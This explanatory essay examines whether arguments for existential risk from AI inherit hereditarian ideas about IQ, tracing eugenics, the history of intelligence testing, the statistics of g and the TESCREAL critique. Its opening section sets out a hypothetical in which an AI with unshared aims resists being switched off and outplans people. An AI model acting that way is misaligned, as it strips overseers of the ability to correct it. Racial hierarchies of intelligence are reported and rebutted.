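# Does the Case for AI Risk Inherit Hereditarian Ideas about IQ?

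## The two bodies of thought that the charge connects

Some researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its future, a danger usually called existential risk. Critics charge that arguments for this risk rank minds on a single scale of general intelligence, and that the scale comes from IQ testing, eugenics and race science. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argued that fear of superintelligent machines draws on an old habit of equating intelligence with the right to rule. The link has since reached general audiences. In *Weaponizing IQ* (2026), an NPR radio episode on the eugenic past of intelligence testing, the hosts asked whether anyone should still rank human intelligence now that AI companies talk of "super intelligence".

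### The argument for existential risk from AI

The argument begins with ability. AI systems already outperform people at some tasks, and developers are working to add more. Future systems might also surpass people in the abilities they use to get their way in the world, such as doing science, writing software, planning over months, making money and persuading others. People dominate other large animals through abilities like these and hardly at all through strength. An AI system that surpassed people in them, or a great many copies of it, could in principle take decisions away from people.

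That would do little harm if the system's aims matched those of the people around it. The worry is that training may not produce this match. Developers repeatedly adjust a modern system towards behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than writing out its aims, and several different aims can produce the same good score. Similarly, a salesman whose bonus depends on customer ratings may learn to look after his customers or to pester them for five stars, and for a while his manager cannot tell which.

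A company that finds a fault in ordinary software can switch the program off and repair it. An AI system with an aim that people do not share would have a reason to prevent this, since it could not achieve its aim once switched off. If it also surpassed people at planning and persuasion, it might succeed, and then nobody could correct the fault.

Each part of this argument is a claim about what may happen, and sceptics reject one part or another. In a 2014 newspaper article that Cave quotes, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors stated the conclusion that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. They also wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". The argument as set out above doesn't use the word "intelligence". Writers introduce it when they shorten the list of abilities to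 "more intelligent than us", or to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains of interest. The charge is aimed at this shorthand, because "more intelligent" sounds like "taller", as if a single quantity decided the comparison.

### Scales, rankings and profiles

On their school reports, Ada has 80 in mathematics and 60 in French, and Ben has 60 in mathematics and 90 in French. Each report is an ability profile, a list of separate abilities with a level for each. Comparing the two profiles doesn't determine who is the better pupil. A head teacher can average the marks to put the children on a scale, a single quantity on which each has a position, with Ada at 70 and Ben at 75. Listing their names in order of average gives a ranking, which shows who is ahead but not by how much.

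But the head teacher chose the weights. If mathematics counted twice, Ada would lead by 73 to 70. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. For example, Cara, with 85 and 95, ranks above both whichever subject the head teacher favours.

IQ testing also turns a profile into a scale. A person does a set of short, varied tasks, and the tester converts the results into one number that shows where the person stands relative to others of the same age, with the average set at 100. Psychologists' statistical reason for using one number is the general factor, or g, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The history below is mostly about what the testers took the number to mean and what they hoped to do with it.

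### Galton and Binet

Francis Galton, an English scientist and half-cousin of Charles Darwin, held that mental ability is inherited. For *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he searched biographical dictionaries and the alumni records of Oxford and Cambridge and drew up pedigrees of leading English families, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Francis Galton, about 1865*. He found that eminent men tended to have eminent relatives, and he attributed this to heredity. But his method could hardly separate heredity from upbringing, because a judge's son benefits from his father's schooling, money and friends as well as his genes. The book also ranked races by intellect, decades before intelligence tests existed. Galton put Europeans above the "lower races" and Aboriginal Australians at least one grade below Africans, as Unseen Histories' *The Disturbing Visions of Francis Galton* recounts.

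Galton wrote in *Essays in Eugenics* that he had coined the word "eugenics" in his 1883 book *Human Faculty*. Eugenics is the programme of improving a population by controlling who has children. *The Origins of Eugenics*, from Facing History & Ourselves, reprints Galton's definition of it as the "science of improving stock" by any influence that helps the "more suitable races or strains of blood" to win out sooner over the rest. He thought the poor were poor because they were less able, and wanted to discourage them from having children. But Cave notes that he counted zeal and hard work, alongside ability, as the sources of achievement.

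The first test that resembles a modern one had a much smaller purpose. The French government had asked the psychologist Alfred Binet for a way to find children who needed special teaching. In his 1905 test, children copied figures, gave their names and counted coins. Binet used the results to work out each child's "mental age", the age at which a typical child does equally well, and compared it with the child's real age. Owen (1984), in *Inventing The SAT*, reports that Binet doubted whether the scale suited ordinary pupils and saw great potential for abuse. Kanjirathinkal (2024), in *Intelligence and race*, says he recommended the test for every pupil, which is hard to reconcile with Owen's account, though both describe a tool for schools.

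### Terman, the army and Brigham

The American psychologists who took up the test had larger plans for it. Henry Goddard, who ran a school for the "feeble-minded" in New Jersey, translated Binet's work in 1910 and wanted to use the tests to pick out people who should never become parents. Lewis Terman of Stanford University published his revision, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916 and popularised the intelligence quotient, or IQ. The quotient, an idea of the German psychologist William Stern, was originally mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a child of eight who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. The division makes little sense for adults, and testers have since replaced it with the comparison to people of the same age.

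Terman found an average IQ of 107 among children of upper-class families and 93 among working-class children. He attributed the gap to genes rather than the children's homes, though his figures fit either explanation. He also predicted that testing would uncover "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence" and would ultimately result in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". Historians and psychologists call the underlying view hereditarianism. It holds that differences in IQ between individuals are largely genetic and, in the strong form that Terman held, that differences between races and classes are too. A person can accept this claim about causes without supporting eugenics as a policy, but Terman and Goddard supported both.

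Intelligence testers got their mass data from the First World War. When the United States entered the war in 1917, Robert Yerkes, a Harvard psychologist, got permission to test recruits, and about 1.7 million men took either Alpha, a written test, or Beta, a pictorial test for men who could not read English. Owen reproduces some of Alpha's questions, including what Crisco was (a food product), what kind of animal a Percheron is (a horse), and what people called the Brooklyn baseball team. A recruit who had grown up in a village near Naples had no hope of answering these, however clever he was. Alpha worked poorly even for native speakers. A critic pointed out in 1923 that the most common score on six of its eight parts was zero.

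Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped to run the tests, drew the most ambitious conclusions from them in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), which has a foreword by Yerkes. He ranked races with "Nordics" at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. According to Snyderman and Herrnstein (1983), in *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924*, he also concluded that the tests measured innate intelligence, that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe came from inferior stock, and that the United States should admit only Nordics.

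One result in the army data should have made Brigham reconsider. Foreign-born men who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years scored the same as native-born men, while recent arrivals scored lower. The obvious explanation is that people who live in America longer learn more of what American tests cover. Brigham concluded instead that each new wave of immigrants was less intelligent by birth than the one before. He argued that language could not be the cause, because scores rose with years of residence as much on Beta, which involved no language, as on Alpha. But Beta was still an American test, and soldiers took it under time pressure, with an examiner miming the instructions. The army's own testers had already warned that familiarity with American life could affect scores on it.

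Many people said so at the time. Edwin Boring, a psychologist who had helped design and analyse the army tests, listed five other explanations of the scores and wrote that Brigham was probably wrong. William Bagley showed that recruits from states with more efficient schools tended to have higher Alpha scores. In a 1924 review, excerpted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, the Black educator Horace Mann Bond warned that many uses of the tests had degenerated into propaganda. Belief in a racial hierarchy of intellect was common among the early testers but never unanimous in their profession.

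Brigham's influence on policy is disputed. In 1924 Congress passed an immigration law that sharply cut arrivals from southern and eastern Europe, and Cave counts Brigham's work among its causes. Snyderman and Herrnstein searched the records and found that Congress took almost no notice of intelligence testing. Herrnstein was not neutral, since he later co-wrote the best-known hereditarian book of the century. But Owen, who despises Brigham's book, found the two persuasive on this point because he thought the legislators' own prejudices were enough to explain the law.

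In 1930 Brigham partly retracted the book. He wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between national and racial groups, and that his own study had been "without foundation". Owen shows that this retraction was narrower than the full recantation later accounts often describe. In it, Brigham gave the book only two sentences, objected only to "existing tests", and did not mention Black Americans. By then he had also adapted Army Alpha into the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which American colleges went on to use for admissions.

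### *The Bell Curve* and the present revival

The scale of Nazi eugenics discredited the practice in Britain and the United States, but the hereditarian claim survived. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that schemes to raise the IQs of Black children mostly failed because of genetic limits. Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve* in 1994. In Kanjirathinkal's summary, they argued that race and IQ were genetically linked and that poverty and crime were partly due to low IQ, and they feared that America was dividing into castes by test score. Galton's worry that the less able would outbreed the more able also returned. Critics replied that the data were unreliable and that the conclusions went far beyond what the data supported.

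Such work is still being published. *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology* (Bird, Jackson and Winston 2024) counts more than 350 articles and books since 2012 claiming that racial gaps in test scores, income or crime are partly or mainly genetic. Some of the funding comes from the technology industry. *Race Science Inc*, an undercover investigation by the British anti-racism group HOPE not hate, found that the Pioneer Fund, which was founded in 1937 and paid for such research after the Second World War, had in effect reappeared as the Human Diversity Foundation. It also found that Andrew Conru, who created the dating site Adult Friend Finder, had given the foundation $1.3 million. When the group contacted him, Conru said he would cut ties.

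David Robert Grimes, who writes on disinformation, made the wider accusation against the industry in a Scientific American opinion piece, *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*. Part of his evidence is that the investors David Sacks and Peter Thiel praised a 2023 book by Richard Hanania, who had earlier written under a pseudonym for white supremacist websites and says he has given up those views. One donor and two investors who praised a book are a small sample of an industry. Outside the industry, the language of IQ has become blunter. Goodman and Sear (2026) report in *‘Race realism’* that President Trump called people from Somalia "low-IQ people" at Davos in 2026.

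### Where the science stands on race and IQ

Nobody disputes that the average IQ scores of Black and white Americans differ, but people disagree about why. Bird and colleagues, writing in the journal of the American Psychological Association, describe a "strong scientific consensus" against the claim that evolved genetic differences between races explain differences in cognitive ability. They say a serious case for that claim would have to show what biologists must show when they think natural selection has shaped a trait: that variation in the trait has a genetic basis, that the trait affects how many offspring survive, how it does so, and that experiments support this account. They argue that the best-known hereditarians never tried to show these things.

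Geneticists have taken the same side. *Genomic research is at risk from ‘race science’ activists’ discredited ideas* (Newman and Georgiou, 2024), a letter on behalf of organisations of researchers and clinicians in human genetics, points out that genetic variation is greater within self-identified racial groups than between them. IQ scores can also change faster than genes can. Scientific American's piece cites a rise of 26.3 points in Kenya between 1984 and 1998, alongside better nutrition, health and parental literacy, and reports that iodine deficiency in childhood lowers scores by about 12 points.

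The newest material in the argument is ancient DNA. In April 2026 a Harvard team published a study in *Nature* of the genomes of 15,836 people who lived across West Eurasia. The team found that combinations of gene variants that predict cognitive test performance in living people had become more common there over the past ten thousand years. Proponents of race science now cite such work. Anthropology.net's newsletter *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) replies that the evidence counts against them by the standards of the geneticists who built these genetic tools. The finding also concerns change over time within one region, so it does not show how that region compares with any other.

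All of this concerns races. Whether genes account for some of the differences between individuals is a separate question, and so is whether a single number describes a person's abilities well.

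## The general factor g and what hereditarians add to it

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman gave a statistical basis to the idea that one number could sum up a person's abilities when he measured how closely children's abilities go together in *General Intelligence*. Hereditarians relied on this general factor, g, from early on. Lewis Terman drew on it when he revised Binet's test for American schools, and Arthur Jensen defended it throughout his career. But g is a finding about test scores, and getting from it to the hereditarian claim about genes takes several further steps.

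### From school marks to one factor

Spearman took some of his data from a private school that mostly prepared boys for Harrow. He had their examination ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics, which he adjusted for age. ("English" meant all lessons taught in English, including history, geography and scripture.) He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear on a single-stringed instrument, and he obtained a ranking of their musical ability. Thirty-three boys took part, but the figures for pitch and music come from the 22 who had music lessons.

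For each pair of measures he calculated a correlation. This is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when a boy's rank in one doesn't help predict his rank in the other. It is negative when boys who rank high in one tend to rank low in the other.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
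| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on one factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. A boy who did well in French tended to do well in mathematics too and, more surprisingly, to hear finer differences in pitch. Psychologists have since found positive correlations among many kinds of test in many countries. Krakauer (2026) notes this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* before applying the same methods to AI models.

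Spearman's explanation was that every subject draws on one common ability, plus something specific to that subject. Suppose French marks correlate with the common factor at 0.88, which is called the loading of French on the factor. If the factor is the only thing French and English have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Spearman observed a correlation of 0.67, so the loading of English must be 0.67 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.76.

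The multiplication follows from the model. If the marks and g are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1, a boy's French mark is 0.88 × g plus a remainder, and his English mark is 0.76 × g plus another remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with g and with each other. On these scales, the correlation is the average, over all the boys, of the French mark times the English mark. When the two expressions are multiplied out, every term with a remainder in it averages to zero, which leaves 0.88 × 0.76 × the average of g². The average of g² is 1, so the correlation is 0.67.

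Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. For French and English this is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, so more than half of the variation in the boys' English marks had no connection with their French marks.

Nobody observes the factor directly, so the loading of French has to be calculated from the table. You multiply French's correlations with two other subjects and divide by the correlation between those two. Their loadings cancel, leaving the square of the loading of French. With classics and mathematics this gives 0.83 × 0.67 ÷ 0.70 = 0.79, and the square root is 0.89. Other pairs give loadings from 0.84 to 0.98, and a fit to the whole table gives 0.88. The same fit puts English at 0.80 instead of 0.76, because it takes all fifteen correlations into account at once. With the six loadings in the bottom row, the model reproduces all fifteen correlations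 to within 0.06.

This is factor analysis in its simplest form, and it summarizes the table well. Spearman went further and concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function", adding in brackets "or group of Functions". Much of the later dispute is about whether there is one function or several. He also thought that examiners could now work out how far high marks in Greek show that a man can command troops or administer provinces. This is close to equating intelligence with the right to rule, which Cave objects to.

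Some of Spearman's evidence was thin. In a village school in Berkshire, he compared 24 children's sharpness of hearing, sight and touch with how clever other people thought they were. To measure common sense outside school, he asked the two oldest children to rank the others. The average correlation was 0.38. He then corrected for measurement error by dividing by a figure for how closely his measures of the same thing agreed, which raised the correlation to 1.01, higher than a correlation can be. He averaged this with the result of a second formula to get 1.00, and concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide completely. The sample was too small and the corrections too large to settle the matter.

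The one-factor model also fails on larger sets of tests. Two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on g allow, because both also depend on knowing words. Spearman had seen something similar when he found that two Latin marks, or two French marks, had more in common than a Latin mark and a French mark. Other psychologists kept finding such clusters, and in 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities in place of a single general one. But these abilities correlated with one another, so analyzing them again produced a general factor. The usual model today is a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. According to Krakauer, a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of human tests.

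### The same correlations without a general cause

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson accepted Spearman's figures but not his explanation. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) wrote that Spearman's cases were "by no means 'crucial'" because they were equally consistent with a general ability and with none. He built artificial test scores from dice throws and produced the same orderly table of correlations with no element common to all the scores.

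His idea, now known as the sampling model, is that the mind has a very large number of small independent elements, which Thomson later called bonds, and that people differ at random in how strong each one is. Each test draws on some of these elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. If there are 1,000 elements and each of two tests draws 500 at random, about 250 will count in both tests. That is half of what goes into each score, so the two scores will correlate at about 0.5. If one test draws a fraction p of the elements and another a fraction q, the correlation is about the square root of p × q.

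So the square root of p behaves exactly like a loading. If French draws on 77% of the elements and English on 58%, their marks correlate at the square root of 0.77 × 0.58, which is 0.67, the figure Spearman found. This correlation comes from the overlap between the elements each test draws on, without any general ability. If ten tests each drew on a random half of the elements, only about one element in a thousand would count in all ten.

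In Thomson's model, the sum of all a person's elements, including those a given test does not draw on, correlates with each test at the square root of p, just as g would. *Measuring mental capacity: Thomson's bonds model and Spearman's g-model compared*, which works out how to fit Thomson's model to real scores, concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable although they imply radically different pictures of the brain. More test scores of the usual kind would therefore not decide between them. An earlier paper that revived the model, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), notes that Thomson had seen as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor.

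Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. He also points out that Thomson himself did not present the model as an account of how the mind physically operates. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a modern critic of g, makes the same concession. In a passage quoted on the LessWrong page *g a statistical myth*, he says he offers the model only to prove that the usual evidence for a single common cause is no such evidence, not as a serious depiction of thought. The LessWrong writer would find Shalizi more convincing if he had a theory that was at least fairly plausible psychologically, fitted the data and contained nothing resembling g. That is a reasonable thing to want from a rival theory, but Shalizi can show that the usual evidence doesn't establish a common cause without explaining what actually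 produces that evidence.

Two more recent theories offer psychological explanations for why abilities correlate. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that abilities correlate because they help each other grow as children develop. A child who reads a lot learns more words, which makes reading easier, so the child reads more. They called this mutualism and borrowed the equations from ecology, where the same mathematics describes species that benefit each other.

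In the mutualism model, each ability grows towards its own limit, and every other ability pushes it somewhat higher. With just two abilities, growth ends when reading equals its own limit plus m times vocabulary, and vocabulary equals its own limit plus m times reading, where m is how strongly each ability raises the other. Even if the two limits are unrelated across children, so that there is no general factor at the start, the final levels will correlate at 2m ÷ (1 + m²). If m is 0.4, the correlation is 0.69, about what Spearman found for French and English. Mutualism also predicts that a gain in one ability will speed up later gains in another, which researchers can check by testing the same children repeatedly.

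The second theory, process overlap theory, concerns what happens during a test. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, who published it in 2016, hold that any mental test calls on several processes. Some are specific, such as knowing words or rotating shapes in the mind, while others, such as holding several things in mind at once or ignoring distractions, are needed in almost every kind of test. These executive processes can act as a bottleneck. Suppose a puzzle needs both steady attention and a good vocabulary, and a pupil has a 90% chance of coping with the words but only a 50% chance of keeping track of the puzzle. Her chance of solving it is 45%, and a better vocabulary could raise that to 50% at most. The same limit will affect her in an arithmetic test and a test with shapes, so her scores on all of them will be lower. The theory also explains why tests of abstract reasoning, which rely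 heavily on these processes, usually have high loadings on g.

There are several executive processes, and a person can be good at holding things in mind but bad at ignoring distractions. So they are not simply g under another name, as a critic might argue. On this theory, g is an average over whatever processes the tests happen to share.

Krakauer calls the statistical regularity *psychometric g* and the single capacity that supposedly causes it *psychological g*. The sampling model, mutualism and process overlap theory all explain the regularity without a single cause. Test scores will predict the same things whichever account is right, so the choice between them matters mainly for interventions. If one capacity causes the correlations, improving it would raise every score, but if they come from overlap, strengthening one skill should improve only the tasks that use it.

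### Differences between people

Even if a single cause produced the correlations, it would be a cause of differences between people. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues have stressed that such a factor model describes how a population varies, and that this doesn't imply each person's mind is structured the way the model is.

Patterns between people can be the opposite of patterns within one person. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they are more practised, but any typist who speeds up will make more. A psychologist who studied only the differences between typists would conclude that speed goes with accuracy, and would wrongly advise a typist to speed up to make fewer mistakes.

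The general factor g depends entirely on variation among people. Suppose a town consisted of 10,000 exact copies of one woman, all with the same upbringing. Each could reason, remember and speak as well as the original, but a psychologist who tested them would find only random slips, with no correlations between tests and no general factor. Spearman dealt with a milder case when critics cited low correlations among students at Columbia University. He answered partly that universities select the most able, which makes their students more alike and shrinks the correlations among them.

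So it makes no sense to say that someone's thinking is 60% g, or to treat g as a quantity that a mind contains. A g score gives a person's place relative to others who took the tests, as a finishing position does for a runner in a race. It doesn't describe what all the test-takers have in common. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, connect this to an old split in psychology between research on the general mechanisms of thought and research on how people differ, and they argue for models that cover both.

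The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise separates g from the general intelligence that distinguishes humans from chimpanzees. Whether there is a general factor among AI models is a different question, and answering it would require studying a population of models.

### Is g a thing?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He charged psychologists with reification, the error of treating an abstraction as a physical object. He argued that Spearman and his successors took a number produced by a calculation, decided it was a thing in the head, and then looked for its location in the brain and the genes behind it.

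Gould made two mathematical points about g. First, any table in which all the correlations are positive will yield a strong first factor, so finding one is not evidence of a common cause. He gave the example of his own age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese, which all rose over the same years and would therefore load strongly on one factor. Second, the analyst chooses the axes. An analyst can describe the same scores with one general factor and some residual factors, or rotate the axes, as Thurstone did, and describe them just as accurately with several separate abilities and no g. Gould thought that if g vanishes when the axes are rotated, it can hardly be an object.

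Psychometricians have several answers. One is that they never said it was an object. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe intelligence as a construct, something researchers cannot observe but infer from patterns in behaviour, and point out that other sciences have constructs too, such as energy in physics and fitness in biology. Spearman wrote in 1904 that "thingness" was a crutch for popular thought with "no place in strict natural science". But Science News' *Essence of g* recounts that he came to regard g as more than a statistic and linked it to a "mental energy", and Gould's description fits that later view.

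A second answer is that the separate abilities Thurstone got by turning the axes correlate with one another once the analyst allows them to, and a factor analysis of those correlations produces g again. Test designers also get nearly the same g from different materials. Krakauer cites work in which the factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. By contrast, the price of Swiss cheese and the population of Mexico correlate over the years, but cheese prices and population would not correlate across countries. These results seem a good reply to the suggestion that g is an accident of the analyst's choices.

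Psychometricians add that g predicts outcomes outside the testing room, such as educational attainment and job performance. This shows that the scores carry real information, but not that g is a cause, because a summary can also predict well. A share index, for example, is an average of share prices. It reliably indicates whether pension funds have had a good year, but no one thinks it causes individual share prices to rise or fall.

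The comparison between g and energy is limited. Physicists can calculate a moving object's energy from its mass and speed, and they know how much heat it will produce when it stops. Nobody can do anything similar with g. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Akbay contrasts intelligence tests with thermometers. The earliest thermometers responded to air pressure as well as temperature, and physicists improved the instrument and the theory of heat together, using each to correct the other. Akbay argues that intelligence testing never had this mutual correction. Testers relied on teachers' judgements to construct the tests and on correlations among test scores to justify them, so definitions, tests and theories of intelligence were used to support one another. He calls this "degenerate bootstrapping". He allows that modern tests are more reliable and less biased than the old ones, but thinks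 the technology has improved without a better understanding of what the tests measure.

Gould was right that factor analysis can't establish a cause, but wrong if he meant that g is therefore arbitrary. His argument is also limited because reification is only a mistake about what kind of thing g is. Someone could treat g as just a convenient average and still believe that groups differ in that average for genetic reasons.

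### From g to genes

Strong hereditarians make three separate claims: that scores on different tests correlate, that a single underlying ability explains the correlations, and that differences in this ability between races or classes are largely genetic. The evidence for the correlations is excellent. They do not establish a single ability, because they would also appear if the tests drew on overlapping abilities or if different abilities helped one another develop. Even if a single ability were physically real, nutrition, illness or schooling might affect it, so differences in it could be environmental.

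Spearman's paper already contains a small example of treating scores as measures of innate ability. He adjusted the boys' examination order for age by comparing each boy's rank in school with his rank in age, and wrote that the result could provisionally stand for "Native Capacity". But this adjustment removed only the effect of age, so a boy with a good tutor or many books at home would have kept his whole advantage.

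Jensen made the most direct use of g in the argument about race. Spearman had remarked that the gap between Black and white Americans varied from test to test, and Jensen turned this into the hypothesis that the gap is largest on the tests with the highest loadings on g. To check it, he calculated the correlation between the tests' loadings and the gaps. Critics have disputed both his method and his data, but even if the pattern were exactly as he described, it would not show what caused the gap. If two groups differed in g and in nothing else, the gap on each test would equal its loading times the gap in g, and the correlation would be perfect whether the gap in g came from genes, lead in the water pipes or worse schools.

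Hereditarians therefore need separate evidence about genes, and they usually turn to heritability. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance, in a particular population at a particular time, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' IQs correlated at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, a standard rough method would double the difference and put heritability at 60%. The method assumes that families treat fraternal twins as similarly as they treat identical ones.

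Studies of this kind find that IQ is substantially heritable within the populations they cover, but the word "heritable" can mislead. Genes tightly control how many fingers people have, yet the heritability of finger number is low because most people with fewer than ten fingers lost the others in accidents. Heritability also depends on circumstances. If a government gave every child an equally good education, the heritability of school results would rise without any genetic change, because one environmental source of difference would disappear. A highly heritable trait can still be influenced. A review article summarised by the website Multiple Intelligences Oasis reports that adoption into middle-class homes can significantly raise the IQs of working-class children.

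Heritability within two populations can't explain a gap between them. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard illustration in 1970, in reply to Jensen. In his example, a grower plants two random handfuls of genetically varied seed corn in separate trays. Every seed in one tray gets the same complete mixture of nutrients, and every seed in the other gets the same poor mixture. Because conditions within each tray are identical, the differences in height there are entirely genetic, so heritability is 100% in both. But the plants in the rich tray will be taller on average, and that difference is entirely due to the nutrients, since the seeds were divided at random. With other seeds and soils, the difference between the trays could be genetic while the heritability within each stayed the same, so heritability within the trays doesn't show whether the difference between them is genetic.

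Hereditarians accept the logic but reply that the genetic explanation is still more likely. *The Bell Curve* gives a version of this argument. IQ scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15 points. If heritability is 60%, environment accounts for 40% of the variance, and environmental differences alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. For environment alone to explain a 15-point gap between groups, their average environments would have to differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. The average member of the lower-scoring group would then have an environment at roughly the sixth percentile of the other group's, which Herrnstein and Murray thought implausible.

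The calculation works only if the groups' environments differ in the same ways as environments differ within one group. This isn't true of Lewontin's trays. All the variation within a tray is genetic, so the same calculation would wrongly rule out an environmental gap between the trays. Similarly, a twin study within either group would not detect something that affects nearly all the members of one group and hardly any of the other, as legal segregation did. Scores also change over time by more than the calculation would suggest. If heritability had been 60% in Kenya too, the 26.3-point rise there would mean that the average environment improved by nearly 2.8 standard deviations in fourteen years.

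## Four different claims inside the charge

Critics who connect arguments for AI risk with IQ science often make several claims at once. The claim of descent is that AI risk writers took their idea of intelligence from IQ testers and eugenicists. The claim of resemblance is that AI risk writers, like the eugenicists, rank minds on a single scale and tie a mind's rank to the right to rule. Some critics also suggest a motive, that people whose status rests on their intelligence fear being outranked. The claim of dependence is that the argument for AI risk fails without that scale.

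These claims need different evidence and matter in different ways. Suppose a bridge inspector learns that the designer copied his method from a disgraced engineer, that the bridge looks like one that collapsed, and that the designer earns a commission on the steel. These are good reasons to check the plans carefully, but none of them would make the bridge fall, as a cable too weak for its load would.

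### Descent

A critic can put the descent claim in three steps:

1. IQ testers and eugenicists developed the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, which people have in different amounts.
2. AI risk writers took this idea from them, either directly or through other movements.
3. So the idea of intelligence in arguments for AI risk comes from IQ testing and eugenics.

The best-known version is by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is about seven overlapping movements. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, spells out the acronym on its page *TESCREAL* as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

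Transhumanists want people to use technology to live much longer and gain new abilities. Extropians and cosmists also hope to settle space and create minds very different from ours, and singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

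Gebru and Torres use these movements to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that the "normative framework" driving much of this effort grew out of twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They conclude that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain.

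*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises how Gebru and Torres connect Galton to AGI. They divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to change who had children. Second-wave eugenicists, starting in the 1990s, hoped to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres place the seven movements in the second wave. They say that all seven grew out of transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and so "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". One link is the biologist Julian Huxley. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a section-by-section guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

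Their evidence about IQ is more specific. Jaiswal quotes their statement that the "obsession with IQ can be traced back to first-wave eugenicists", and reports that they cite support within the seven movements for the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Globaia lists further examples. In messages to an Extropian mailing list in 1996, leading members ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal metric that subtracted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and added points only for an IQ above 120. In the first book on AGI, published in 2007, contributors wrote that general intelligence was an unpopular subject because of controversies "stoked by *The Bell Curve*".

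The mailing list and the scoring system show that some people in these movements held hereditarian views or rated one another by IQ. That is a serious matter for anyone who works with them. It's weaker evidence about where the idea of intelligence in the argument for AI risk came from, because an organisation could choose its staff by IQ and still worry about AI for reasons unrelated to IQ. The remark in the 2007 book is more relevant, since it suggests that some people in the field knew they were using a phrase with a history in psychology. But the remark is about the goal of building AGI, which is what Gebru and Torres's paper mainly criticises. The paper treats the fear of AGI as the counterpart of that goal.

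The fear is also older than IQ testing. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day be to people what people are to horses and dogs. *Hereditary Genius* came out six years later, and Binet's test in 1905. Butler had been reading Darwin, so his letter has its own connections with Victorian biology, but his worry didn't depend on measuring intelligence.

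In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan accepts that the label has some use. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless people stop developing it, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is letting sick people die. But both assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

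Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may be convinced that advanced AI is dangerous and have no interest in transhumanism. Many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which examines what people mean by AGI, makes a similar point in more neutral terms, warning that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

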